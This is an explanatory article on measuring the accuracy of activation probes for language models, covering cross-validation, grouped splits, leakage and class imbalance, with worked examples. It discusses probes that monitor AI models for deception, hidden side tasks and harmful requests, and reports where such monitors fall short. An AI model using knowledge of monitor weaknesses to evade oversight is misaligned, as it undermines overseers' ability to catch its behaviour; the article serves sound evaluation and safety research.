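# Measuring the accuracy of language-model probes on small labelled datasets: how the split affects the result

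## What a probe is and what its held-out accuracy estimates

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a language model, usually to predict something about the text, such as whether an answer is honest or a request is dangerous. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which might hold 4,096 numbers in a model of moderate size. Researchers don't need to know what any single number represents, because the probe learns from labelled examples which combination of numbers goes with which label.

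Probes are appealing mainly because they add almost no computation. They run on activations that the model computes anyway, whereas monitoring every conversation with a second language model can double the computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google has put into its public Gemini models. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used probes to find conversations in which the model's output could do serious harm. To detect deception, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on statements that the model itself believes to be false, and used them to catch AI agents working on a hidden side task. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in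 *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a probe to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Reliable labels are scarce. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that research on deception detection lacks examples that anyone can confidently call deceptive or honest. Labelling a transcript as strategic deception requires a claim about what the model believes and wants, and the usual ways of producing such transcripts make that claim uncertain. For example, a model told to play a liar may just be following instructions, and a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes.

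Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts by narrowing what the probe had to detect. The false statements in their training examples contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the same transcript, so the labels do not depend on which model is under study. Models rarely deceive unprompted, so to get lies from the models themselves the team had to use deception games, pressure and disreputable personas. Human judgements of grammaticality are also expensive, so Wang and colleagues used them only for testing and trained on artificially damaged sentences. Someone studying one behaviour of one model has fewer such options and may have only a hundred examples.

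### From a prompt to a score

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used 100 prompts that each asked for something mildly at odds with the values developers train into their models, such as a message with an unkind premise. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, replied to 42 of them with a clarifying question instead of an answer. Jalal-Kamali wanted to know whether the model's activations before it began its reply could be used to predict which of the two it would give.

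A model with 80 layers produces 4,000 activations for a 50-token prompt, and the simplest kind of probe uses one of them. Jalal-Kamali used the last token of the prompt. In models of this type, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the last prompt token is the only position where the activation can depend on the whole prompt but not on the answer. Jalal-Kamali recorded activations at every fourth layer and trained a separate probe at each.

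The right layer and tokens depend on the task. To judge how much is at stake in a conversation, McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of the same model. They found that probes using only the last token did consistently poorly, while a probe that averaged over all the tokens was among their best. They suspect this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

Write h for the chosen activation, a list of d numbers. Logistic regression, the usual choice of probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds everything up:

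s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

The score s converts to a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, and anything above 0 counts as a prediction of the positive class, here "deceptive". Training means finding the weights w and the offset b that minimise the following quantity over N labelled examples, with y equal to 1 for a deceptive example and 0 for an honest one:

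−(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + α (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

The first part grows when the probe assigns a low probability to the true label. The second part, the L2 penalty, grows with the size of the weights, and the setting α determines its strength. *LogisticRegression* in the Python library scikit-learn applies an L2 penalty by default, but the user sets C, the inverse of the penalty's strength, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty.

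### Why accuracy on the training data is worthless

A hypothetical dataset has 240 prompts, made from 60 scenarios with four wordings each. All four wordings of a scenario share a label, which records whether the model's answer is deceptive (30 scenarios) or honest (the other 30). The model has 32 layers, and its activation at each layer is a vector of 4,096 numbers.

A probe at one layer then has 4,096 weights and only 240 training examples. Finding weights that give a score of exactly +1 on every deceptive prompt and −1 on every honest one means solving 240 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. A solution exists as long as no prompt's activation vector is an exact weighted sum of the others. This is true whatever the labels are, so a probe can score 100% on its training data even if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

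A flat boundary can separate 240 examples perfectly in far fewer than 4,096 dimensions. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) recounts a result by Thomas Cover about labels assigned by fair coin tosses. In large datasets, a flat boundary almost surely separates the two classes when the number of dimensions is more than half the number of examples, and almost surely fails to when it is less than half. For 240 examples, the threshold is about 120 dimensions. Candès and Sur also calculated the threshold for other cases. When 90% of the random labels belong to one class, it drops to about a quarter of the number of examples, or about 61 dimensions here. Real activations don't meet the theorem's assumptions exactly, since they tend to vary mainly along fewer directions than they have dimensions, but 4,096 is far above both thresholds.

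Jalal-Kamali's case is even more lopsided, with 8,192 numbers per activation and 100 prompts. Jalal-Kamali writes that a probe with so many more numbers than prompts will fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is any real signal.

Even with an L2 penalty, training accuracy is a poor guide to how well a probe classifies new examples. When a boundary separates the classes, logistic regression without a penalty has no best solution, because multiplying all the weights of a separating boundary by ten always improves the fit. The penalty limits this growth and selects one boundary out of infinitely many. A strong penalty may also leave some training examples on the wrong side, but training accuracy is then no better a guide, because it depends on the chosen α.

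### One five-fold cross-validation, step by step

The remedy is to score the probe on examples it did not train on. The simplest way is to set some aside, but with 240 prompts this hurts twice: the probe has less to learn from, and the result depends heavily on which few examples ended up in the test. The user guide scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* recommends k-fold cross-validation for this situation. It divides the data into k parts, called folds, and each fold takes one turn as the test set. On the invented dataset, with k = 5, it goes like this:

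1. Fix the layer and the token, for instance layer 16 and the last token of the prompt. The data are now a table with 240 rows and 4,096 columns.
2. Deal the 60 scenarios into five folds of 12, six deceptive and six honest. Each fold holds 48 prompts, because the four wordings of a scenario stay together.
3. Train a probe on folds 2 to 5, which hold 192 prompts, and use it to score the 48 prompts in fold 1. Anything else that comes from the data, such as the averages for rescaling the activations, must come from those 192 prompts too.
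4. Start again with a fresh probe, leaving out fold 2, and so on until each fold has had its turn.

Every prompt now has one score, from a probe that never trained on it or on any of its other wordings. Suppose the five probes classify 38, 33, 40, 34 and 35 of their 48 test prompts correctly. Their accuracies range from 0.69 to 0.83 and average 0.75. All five might well have scored 100% on their training data.

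### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. It is the obvious measure, and it can mislead badly when one class is larger than the other. Here are eight test prompts from some other dataset, three deceptive and five honest, in order of score:

| Prompt | True label | Score | Prediction | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deceptive | 1.9 | deceptive | yes |
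| 2 | honest | 0.6 | deceptive | no |
| 3 | deceptive | −0.2 | honest | no |
| 4 | honest | −0.5 | honest | yes |
| 5 | deceptive | −0.8 | honest | no |
| 6 | honest | −1.1 | honest | yes |
| 7 | honest | −1.7 | honest | yes |
| 8 | honest | −2.4 | honest | yes |

The probe gets five of eight predictions right, so its accuracy is 0.625. A classifier that ignored the activations and always answered "honest" would have the same accuracy.

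Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of always choosing the larger class. Scikit-learn's page *sklearn.metrics.balanced_accuracy_score* defines it as the average of the recall on each class, where recall is the share of a class that the classifier gets right. The probe in the table correctly classifies one in three deceptive prompts and four in five honest prompts, so its balanced accuracy is (0.33 + 0.80) / 2, or about 0.57. Whatever the class sizes, answering "honest" every time gives (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

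AUC, short for area under the ROC curve, doesn't use the cut-off at 0. It is the share of all pairs of one deceptive and one honest prompt in which the deceptive prompt has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The table has 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. Prompt 1 scores higher than all five honest prompts, prompt 3 higher than four and prompt 5 higher than three, so the AUC is 12/15 = 0.80. Chance is again 0.5.

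The AUC is much higher than the balanced accuracy because the probe ranks the prompts fairly well but the cut-off is too high. With a cut-off of −1 instead of 0, the probe detects all three deceptive prompts with two false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.80.

A high AUC does not guarantee a useful cut-off. McKenzie and colleagues had a probe with a mean AUC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, with the cut-off set to flag only 1% of harmless conversations, their best probe detected about 43% of the high-stakes ones. They concluded that it would be suitable as a first filter followed by a more compute-intensive check, but not as a monitor on its own.

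Jalal-Kamali reported balanced accuracy because the data had 42 clarifying questions and 58 other replies, so a constant guess could have reached a plain accuracy of 0.58. Under five-fold cross-validation, balanced accuracy rose from 0.63 at layer 0 to 0.866 at the best layer. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 when trained on a far smaller Llama model that had not written any of the replies. Ambiguous prompts invite clarifying questions, and any competent model represents that ambiguity, so a good part of the 0.866 may reflect the prompts rather than the larger model's own choice.

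### Three things a reported accuracy may stand for

Reporting the 0.75 from the invented dataset as "the probe has an accuracy of 75%" leaves unclear which probe is meant and what data the figure applies to. Five probes produced that figure, and the usual next step is to discard all five and train a sixth on all 240 prompts.

The claim might be about how often the sixth probe, with its particular weights, will be right on new examples of the same sort, which is what anyone about to deploy it wants to know. The direct way to find out is to set aside 12 scenarios as a single test set, train once on the other 48, and score the probe on the 12 without further changes. Retraining on all 60 afterwards produces a different probe, which, strictly speaking, the test did not measure. Individual probes trained by the same method can differ enough to matter. Kramár and colleagues trained the same designs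 from many random starting points and found enough variation, especially among the more complex designs, that it was worth picking the best on separate validation data. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has only one solution for a given training set, so its variation comes from which examples someone happened to collect.

The claim might instead be about the recipe. If a thousand teams each collected 60 scenarios from the same source and trained a probe in the same way, some probes would be better than others, and the recipe's accuracy is the average of theirs. A researcher comparing two types of probe, or two layers, needs this average, and k-fold cross-validation is the right split for estimating it. It is a poor guide to the accuracy of an individual probe. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for ordinary linear regression that it estimates the average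 error over many training sets, not the error of the one model at hand.

With five folds, each probe is trained on 192 of the 240 prompts, so the average accuracy estimates how well a probe trained on 192 prompts would do. More data generally helps, so cross-validation tends to overstate the error of a probe trained on all 240 a little, as the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out. The overstatement is larger when the probe is still improving quickly with more data. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of forward-looking representations in language models, the score of a control probe rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then to 0.752 as its training set grew from about 218 examples to 421 and then 852. When scores rise that steeply, training on a fifth less data lowers the score. The size of the training set can even change which type of probe scores best. McKenzie and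 colleagues found that their more elaborate probes needed about 100 examples before they outperformed the one that averages over tokens.

Both readings concern new examples "of the same sort", which is a broad phrase. The third possible claim is about data that differ from the training set in a specific way. For the invented dataset, the smallest such difference is a new scenario from the same source. Five-fold cross-validation covers this case only because each fold consists of whole scenarios. If the 240 prompts had been assigned to folds individually, the 0.75 would estimate accuracy on new wordings of scenarios the probe was trained on.

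A harder case is a new kind of data, such as long transcripts of an agent at work when all the training prompts are short questions. No split of the 240 prompts can test that. The test requires examples from elsewhere or, if the dataset has several sources, a split that leaves one source out entirely. McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic conversations and tested on six outside datasets. Kramár and colleagues used only test sets that differed in kind from the training data, and found that existing types of probe, trained on short prompts, did not generalize to long ones. Deception probes have the same problem. Earlier ones had performed well after training on a single pair of contrasting instructions and a simple dataset, but *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that they rely on spurious correlations and raise false alarms on honest responses,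 even in straightforward scenarios.

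## Deciding which examples must stay together

In the five-fold run on the invented dataset, the four wordings of a scenario were always in the same fold. By default, cross-validation code assigns each row to a fold separately, so wordings of one scenario end up on both sides of the split and the probe trains on rewordings of its test prompts. This is one kind of leakage, which occurs whenever information about the test examples reaches training or the choice of settings. A grouped split prevents this kind by keeping related examples on the same side.

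It is easy to put related examples on both sides of a split by mistake. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained probes to judge the answers of a looped model, which runs the same layers several times on each token. In earlier work on that model, Kirin built several rows from each source item and split the rows at random, so some training rows came from the same items as test rows. Kirin lists this as one of two errors that inflated the earlier results; the other was a scorer that learned to favour whichever answer came first. The current version keeps all the answers to a question on the same side of the split and checks this in code.

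### What a random split of the rows measures

Take any test prompt in a random five-fold split of the 240 rows. Its fold holds 47 of the other 239 prompts. The chance that those 47 include all three of its siblings (the other wordings of its scenario) is

(47/239) × (46/238) × (45/237) ≈ 0.007

So more than 99% of test prompts have at least one sibling in the training set, and about half have all three there.

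A hypothetical probe that only matches siblings would find the training prompt most similar to the test prompt and copy its label. If siblings are always the most similar prompts, this probe would get about 238 of the 240 prompts right and guess on the other two, so it would score close to 100%. Under a grouped split, the most similar training prompt would come from a different scenario, and its label would be right about half the time. The score would fall to about 50%, as it should for a probe with no general signal.

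A linear probe doesn't look anything up, but it can do much the same thing. Suppose the activations contain no information about deception. Each one is the sum of two random vectors, one common to all four wordings of the scenario and one unique to the wording, and r is the fraction of the variance that comes from the common part. The simplest linear probe adds up the training activations, counting deceptive ones as positive and honest ones as negative. With y equal to +1 or −1, its score for a new activation h is

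s = Σ yᵢ (hᵢ · h)

where hᵢ · h is the dot product of the two activations: multiply them number by number and add up. If each of the d numbers has a variance of 1, the dot product of two siblings is about r × d. For prompts from different scenarios it averages zero, with a typical size of √d. Each sibling in the training set therefore pushes the score towards the right label by about r × d, while the other 190 or so training prompts add noise that grows only with √d. Working this through for a random five-fold split gives the following accuracies:

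| Dimensions (d) | Siblings share 10% of variance | Siblings share 50% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 72% |
| 4,096 | 83% | 99% |

All four figures should be 50%, and they are with a grouped split. Two prompts that share a tenth of their variance would hardly look like duplicates, but at 4,096 dimensions this is enough to raise accuracy to 83% when the split isn't grouped. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions than they have dimensions, so a real case would probably fall between the two rows.

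A stronger L2 penalty doesn't solve the problem. As the penalty grows, the logistic regression weights shrink towards zero, but with balanced classes their direction approaches that of the simple probe above.

### Finding the groups

Two examples need to stay together if the label of one would help someone guess the label of the other for a reason the probe isn't supposed to use. The activations alone are rarely enough to determine this, so the procedure begins with the history of the data.

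1. Record where every example came from, with a column for each kind of origin: the source question, the scenario, the template, the people or places it mentions, the original of a translation, the prompt behind a sampled answer, and the transcript behind a single token.
2. Compare the texts and the activations to find relatives that the records miss.
3. Give each set of related examples one group identifier. Relations chain together: if prompt 3 is a translation of prompt 7, and prompt 7 is nearly identical to prompt 91, all three need the same identifier.
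4. Split by identifier, for instance with *GroupKFold* in scikit-learn.
5. Verify in code that nothing related crosses the split.

The last two steps take three lines of Python:

```python
for train, test in GroupKFold(n_splits=5).split(X, y, groups):
    for column in (scenario, source_question, duplicate_cluster):
        assert set(column[train]).isdisjoint(column[test])
```

*GroupKFold* already guarantees that no value of *groups* appears in both the training and test sets, but *groups* itself may have been built incorrectly, so the check runs on the original columns.

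Rewordings, translations, repeated samples and neighbouring tokens should nearly always stay together. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sampled at least four attempts at each of 35,854 mathematics problems, giving 144,000 attempts for each of two models. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, since some problems are much harder than others. A probe could therefore predict the outcome of a new attempt just by identifying the problem, so the team put all attempts at a problem on the same side of the split.

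A probe that reads tokens singly adds even more rows. If each of the 240 invented prompts has 50 tokens, the table grows to 12,000 rows. Tokens 40 and 41 of a prompt share a label and nearly all their context. Keeping each prompt's tokens together isn't enough, because the other three wordings of the same scenario could still end up on the other side of the split. The group identifier should still be the scenario.

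Templates and entities (the people, places or things a prompt mentions) need more judgement, because the right grouping depends on what the probe has to generalise to. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) generated 500 arithmetic problems from twelve templates and kept all versions of a problem in one fold. Nearly every test problem therefore shares a template with some training problems. This split suits a claim about new problems of a familiar type, but a claim about unfamiliar types requires holding out whole categories, which a section below covers.

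Examples can be related in two ways, and keeping examples together by one relation can split those that share the other. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained probes to detect which of two demographic groups a sentence mentions. For each kind of bias, they combined 340 contexts, such as a profession in a particular sentence frame, with eight word pairs, such as "man" and "woman". They kept each context in a single fold, so the test sentences had new contexts but the same few words. Keeping each word pair in a single fold would have tested the probes on new words, but would have left only eight groups to divide among the folds. Their near-perfect scores on sentences that all mention a group are therefore evidence that the probes work for familiar words in new contexts.

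### Checking for duplicates that nobody recorded

Records of where examples came from can fail to show that two of them are related. A dataset assembled from several public sources may contain the same question twice, and different prompts can lead to the same short reply. Comparing texts while ignoring capitalization and spacing catches the simplest cases. Subhnil and colleagues used such a check to compare their problems with those in several well-known test sets. They found no matches, but they note that the check cannot detect paraphrased or reformatted duplicates.

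Examining the activations is a second way to check which examples must stay together. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five language models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones, and trained probes to tell the two copies' activations apart. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. A probe should have found little difference between these copies, but with ordinary stratified folds its AUC was close to 1.0. Zolfaghari turned to this check because the score looked too good.

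Each activation in that study was an average over all the tokens of a text, and short or formulaic responses can produce identical or nearly identical averages. Zolfaghari checked which pairs of vectors were bit-for-bit identical, and then whether the two members of each identical pair were in different folds. The remedy was to give each cluster of duplicates an identifier and split by cluster.

Correcting the split removed the effect of the duplicates, but the control's AUC stayed at about 0.99 to 1.00. Zolfaghari concludes that fine-tuning leaves a strong trace in the activations whatever the training data. The duplicates were a flaw in the evaluation, but they can't have been the main reason for the high score. The corrected split was needed to tell whether the score came mainly from the duplicates or from fine-tuning.

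Checking for identical activations finds only exact duplicates, since changing a single word usually alters every number in an activation slightly. One can find near-duplicates by subtracting the average activation from each vector and computing the cosine similarity of every pair, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Without the subtraction, unrelated prompts can look alike, because activations from one model often have a large component in common. The 240 prompts form 28,680 pairs, few enough to compare almost instantly. No similarity threshold works for every dataset, so it's best to sort the pairs from most to least similar and read their texts in that order until the pairs stop being related.

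This check should use the same tokens as the probe, at a layer where the model has combined information across the prompt. In many models, a token's vector before the first layer depends only on the token itself, so if every prompt ends with the same punctuation mark, all 240 last-token vectors are identical there and clustering would put the whole dataset into one group.

Different items can also share an identifier by mistake. Kirin found 195 mathematics items whose identifiers came from row numbers. These numbers repeated across subjects in the source dataset, and the repeated identifiers ended up on both sides of the split. After Kirin removed these items, a probe that picks the best of several candidate answers had an accuracy of 0.627, compared with 0.669 in the previous version. A change in how Kirin scored ties explains only 0.006 to 0.008 of the difference. Leakage may explain much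 of the rest, but removing the items also changed the data, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate its effect. Building each identifier from the dataset's name, subject and row number would have avoided the repeats.

The check also has to cover data from earlier stages of a project. In another experiment, Kirin reused existing probes to decide which branches of a computation to keep. The branch with the best outcome survived 98.5% of decisions across 48 tasks, but 26 of those tasks were in the probes' training set. On the nine tasks that remained after stricter exclusions, the figure was 97.0%. The correction is small here, but a new split for this experiment would not have revealed the overlap.

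Subhnil and colleagues had two overlapping collections of attempts. They wanted to test their probes on 818 failed attempts from the smaller collection, but 815 of these were also in the larger one, which supplied the training data for one of the probes. Each run trained that probe on 528 to 565 of the test attempts. They therefore also tested the probe from each run on only the problems it had not trained on, which left 205 to 242 attempts.

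### What decides how much grouping changes the score

A random split works especially badly on the invented dataset. In four recent studies that tried both kinds of split, the difference was usually small, largely because of how each study was designed.

Recognising a sibling helps a probe only if the sibling's label is informative. In Hai and Li's data it mostly isn't, because each context occurs with both demographic groups. Their experiment E8 compared grouped and random folds on identical data, using two sizes of the language model GPT-2 and four kinds of bias (gender, race, religion and age). When every sentence mentioned a group, random folds raised the AUC by less than 0.0001, but it was already about 1.0 and could hardly rise.

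Their other condition is more informative. Only 30% of the sentences mentioned a group, and the rest had random labels. In their main experiment, grouped folds on six models gave AUCs between 0.67 and 0.73 in this condition, low enough for leakage to raise them considerably. Random folds still added at most 0.011. Hai and Li attribute this small difference to the way they combined words with contexts, and warn that the same may not hold for ordinary text. They recommend grouped folds as the default and suggest using the difference between the two scores as a "cheap leakage meter".

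In the main data of Zolfaghari's study, each question similarly supplies one correct and one incorrect answer. Keeping both answers in the same fold lowered the AUC by less than 0.007 for most models and by 0.0192 for Qwen2.5-7B, the largest drop. Pairs with opposite labels can even lower a score to below chance, as the next section explains.

The strength of the real signal matters as well, because leakage can't add much to a score that is already near the maximum. Goel and colleagues trained probes to detect whether an earlier step in a chain of arithmetic contained a planted error. They compared stratified folds with folds that kept each base problem together:

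| Model | Stratified AUC | Grouped AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 0.991 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 0.991 | 0.994 |

No difference exceeds 0.003, and the grouped score is higher for four of the five models. The grouped scores vary between folds by 0.003 to 0.006 (one standard deviation), so these differences look like noise. Leakage is limited here because the signal is near-perfect and the clean and corrupted versions of a problem carry opposite labels. The comparison is therefore good evidence that these probes don't depend on recognising base problems, but weak evidence that grouping is unnecessary elsewhere.

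The similarity between siblings is easiest to study with neighbouring tokens. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six language models long sequences of letters from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a letter at each step. An ideal observer of the letters can calculate the probability of each hidden state at any moment, and the team trained linear probes to predict those probabilities from the language models' activations. They measured success by R², the fraction of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.

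The main experiment used a random 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions in a sequence to train the probe and the other 4,000 to test it. The processes change slowly, so a test position usually had training positions nearby with almost the same answer. Two stricter tests used either a contiguous split, with the first 1,000 of those positions for training and the next 4,000 for testing, or a different sequence from the same process for testing. Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median R² at the best layer was 0.986 with the random split, 0.970 with the contiguous split and 0.976 on a different sequence.

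The medians hide an exception. One family of processes, called Arch, has a setting that makes it change more slowly as it approaches 1. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, the results were:

| Arch setting | Random positions | Contiguous block | Held-out sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

When a process changes more slowly, neighbouring examples are more alike, so leakage should inflate the random-position score more. Balcells and colleagues offer another explanation, which they have not tested. A short block of a slow process covers only some of the situations the process can produce, so the probe may have had too little variety to learn from. Both effects could contribute. Any comparison between splits has the same ambiguity, because changing the split also changes the training data.

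How much a probe gains from siblings also depends on its capacity. To benefit from them, it must be able to fit an arbitrary label for each group. If the four wordings of a scenario had identical activations, the invented dataset would contain only 60 distinct points. Thomas Cover's result implies that a flat boundary can usually separate 60 randomly labelled points in more than about 30 dimensions. A probe on all 4,096 activation values has far more dimensions than that. A probe restricted to the ten directions along which the activations vary most would have to misclassify some scenarios if the labels were arbitrary, so it would gain less from siblings. A nearest-neighbour classifier is at the other extreme, because it simply copies the label of the closest training example.

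These conditions suggest that a random split will distort the measured accuracy most when the dataset has large groups of near-identical examples that always share a label, especially if the probe is flexible and the real signal is weak. Small labelled datasets often contain such groups, because rewording is the easiest way to turn 60 scenarios into 240 examples.

### What grouping costs, and when a random split is right

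A grouped split makes the invented dataset look smaller, because each test fold of 48 prompts covers only 12 scenarios. A probe that misjudges one scenario will often get all four wordings wrong, which changes the fold's accuracy by about 8 percentage points. This uncertainty comes from having only 60 independent scenarios in the dataset, and grouping just makes it visible. The section on error bars discusses how many independent examples the 240 related prompts are equivalent to.

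With a grouped split, the probe also trains on fewer scenarios. The training set contains 48 of the 60, whereas under a random split it includes at least one wording of nearly all 60. This difference may explain part of the drop in the score, and a final probe trained on all 60 may score slightly higher than the grouped estimate.

Grouping can also make the folds uneven in size. In Goel and colleagues' dataset, each base problem has between two and four versions, so the folds are easy to balance. A dataset of customer conversations, however, might include one user with 500 messages and hundreds of users with two or three. By default, *GroupKFold* reduces the imbalance by assigning groups from largest to smallest, each to the fold that is smallest at the time. With five folds, a group that makes up more than a fifth of the data will still make one fold too large. Limiting the number of examples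 per group, or giving each group the same total weight in the score, keeps one large group from dominating the result. Even folds of equal size may have very different shares of the two classes, which the next section covers.

Grouping can be too strict if the probe will see the same groups again after deployment, because what it learned about those groups will still help. For example, a company might monitor an assistant that receives the same 60 requests every day in slightly different words. The company needs to measure accuracy on new wordings of the same requests, and a random split of the rows estimates this.

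This argument applies only to requests that repeat known scenarios. Suppose 30% of the requests are rewordings of known scenarios and 70% are new, and the probe's accuracy is 0.97 under a random split and 0.75 under a grouped one. The expected accuracy in use is 0.3 × 0.97 + 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.82, so the company needs both figures. It should also compare the probe with a table of the 60 requests and their labels, which might classify the reworded requests just as well.

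Even if the same scenarios recur in use, tokens shouldn't be split at random. A monitor that has learned from the start of a transcript has to judge what comes later, so the probe should be trained on the earlier tokens and tested on the later ones, as with the contiguous block in Balcells and colleagues' study. A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents deception in general still needs to test on unfamiliar scenarios, because a probe could succeed on familiar ones without any such representation.

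Running both a random and a grouped split takes little time with a small dataset, and the difference in accuracy is worth reporting. A large difference strongly suggests that the probe relies on the groups. If the difference is small, that is reassuring about those groups, but the probe may still rely on others that nobody defined. In Zolfaghari's study, grouping by question hardly changed the AUC, but when Zolfaghari reworded a separate set of questions, the AUC fell from nearly 1.0 to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari interprets the drop as a sign that the probes depend on surface phrasing. The fine-tuned models in the rewording test may also have had different training settings from those in the main experiment, which could have contributed to the drop.

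## Balancing the classes across folds, and why scores can fall below chance

A grouped split keeps related examples together, but it doesn't control how many examples of each class end up in each fold. Suppose a dataset has 100 unrelated examples, only 10 of them deceptive, and a random split puts 20 in each of five folds. There is a 43% chance that at least one fold has no deceptive examples. AUC is undefined in such a fold because there are no deceptive-honest pairs to compare, and balanced accuracy is missing one of the two recalls it averages.

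A stratified split gives every fold about the same share of each class. It separates the examples by label, shuffles each class, and divides each class evenly among the folds, so every fold here gets 2 deceptive and 18 honest examples. *StratifiedKFold* in scikit-learn does this for ungrouped data, and the library's cross-validation functions use it by default for classifiers.

Stratifying also removes a less obvious bias. When class shares vary between folds, a class that is overrepresented in the test fold is underrepresented in the training set, which pushes a weak probe's score below chance.

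### Why a surplus in training is a deficit in the test fold

A rule that ignores the activations and always predicts the more common class in the training set can score 0% in leave-one-out cross-validation, where each fold is a single example. With 100 unrelated examples, 50 deceptive and 50 honest, holding out a deceptive example leaves 49 deceptive and 50 honest ones for training, so the rule predicts "honest". Holding out an honest example makes it predict "deceptive". The rule is therefore wrong all 100 times.

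With five stratified folds, the training set always has 40 examples of each class. Whichever class the rule picks, it gets 10 of the 20 test examples right, so it scores 50%. With five random folds, it scores about 42% on average.

The same thing happens with any quantity that has a fixed total. Let ȳ be its average over all N examples, and hold out m of them. The training total is whatever remains after subtracting the test total:

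(N − m) ȳ_train = N ȳ − m ȳ_test

which rearranges to

ȳ_train − ȳ = −(m / (N − m)) × (ȳ_test − ȳ)

If a class makes up a larger share of the test fold than of the whole dataset, it must make up a smaller share of the training set. The deficit in the training set equals the surplus in the test fold times m / (N − m), where m is the number of test examples and N is the total number of examples. With k equal folds this factor is 1/(k − 1), so with five folds the deficit is a quarter as large as the surplus.

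Austin, Pe'er and Korem study this effect on labels in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024). In leave-one-out, the average training label is lower by 1/(N − 1) when the held-out example is positive than when it is negative. A model that outputs the training average therefore scores every positive example below every negative one, so its AUC is 0. The effect persists when more than one example is held out. They correct this by rebalancing the training set so that its average label is the same in every fold. In the example above, dropping one training example of the opposite class would leave 49 of each.

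*Recent paper*, a post on the forum of the statistics software Stan, describes the bias as typically small, although its writer saw the same pattern in other data. For a logistic regression probe, the difference between 49 and 50 examples shifts the offset b by only about 0.02. That hardly matters if the scores of the two classes are several units apart. But if the activations contain no signal and a strong L2 penalty has shrunk the weights almost to zero, the offset determines nearly every prediction. Scikit-learn's logistic regression doesn't penalise the offset by default, so a heavily penalised probe turns into the majority rule.

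### Ten statements about one country

Balancing the classes over the whole dataset doesn't balance them within every part of it. For example, a dataset of true and false statements might include ten about India, five true and five false, and a random split might hold out two of the ten. A probe with no representation of truth might still learn which label is more common among the training statements about India and predict that label, guessing when there is a tie.

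There are 45 ways to choose the two held-out statements. In 20 of them both have the same label, which leaves five training statements with the opposite label and three with theirs, so the rule gets both wrong. In the other 25, the training statements are tied at four each, and guessing gets half right on average. The expected accuracy is

(20/45) × 0 + (25/45) × ½ = 5/18 ≈ 28%

Stratifying by truth value alone doesn't prevent this. A fold with two true statements about India and two false ones about Mexico is balanced, but the rule gets all four wrong if half of the statements about each country are true overall. The effect weakens as the sets grow. With 100 statements about a country and 20 held out, the expected accuracy is about 42%, and with 1,000 statements and 200 held out, it is about 47%.

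In an experiment discussed on a forum in 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks tested whether a linear probe could predict the XOR of two unrelated features from a language model's activations. The XOR is true when exactly one of the features is true, for instance when a statement begins with "Alice:" or contains "not", but not both. The data were about 1,500 statements placing a city in a country and the same number of negated ones. For comparison, Marks shuffled the weights of the model, LLaMA-2-13B, which should destroy any representation of truth. Some probes scored below 50% accuracy, and a commenter asked how that was possible.

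In *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies*, Marks suggested that fitting a probe to truth value was probably like fitting it to random data. If statements about India happened to be true more often than not in the training set, the probe could learn to call them true. But being about India was uncorrelated with being true in the full dataset, so the two had to be negatively correlated in the held-out part.

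Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked whether the training and test sets were independent draws from the same distribution. If they were, and both were large, a probe that found only noise should learn to predict the more common class and do no worse than 50%. Marks replied that the probes were plain logistic regressions with 5,120 inputs, trained on 80% of each set of statements. The training and test sets came from the same distribution but were not independent, and Marks admitted he had never considered that an 80/20 split of a small dataset could cause this. Greenblatt agreed and restated the point with an example of ten statements about India, five true and five false.

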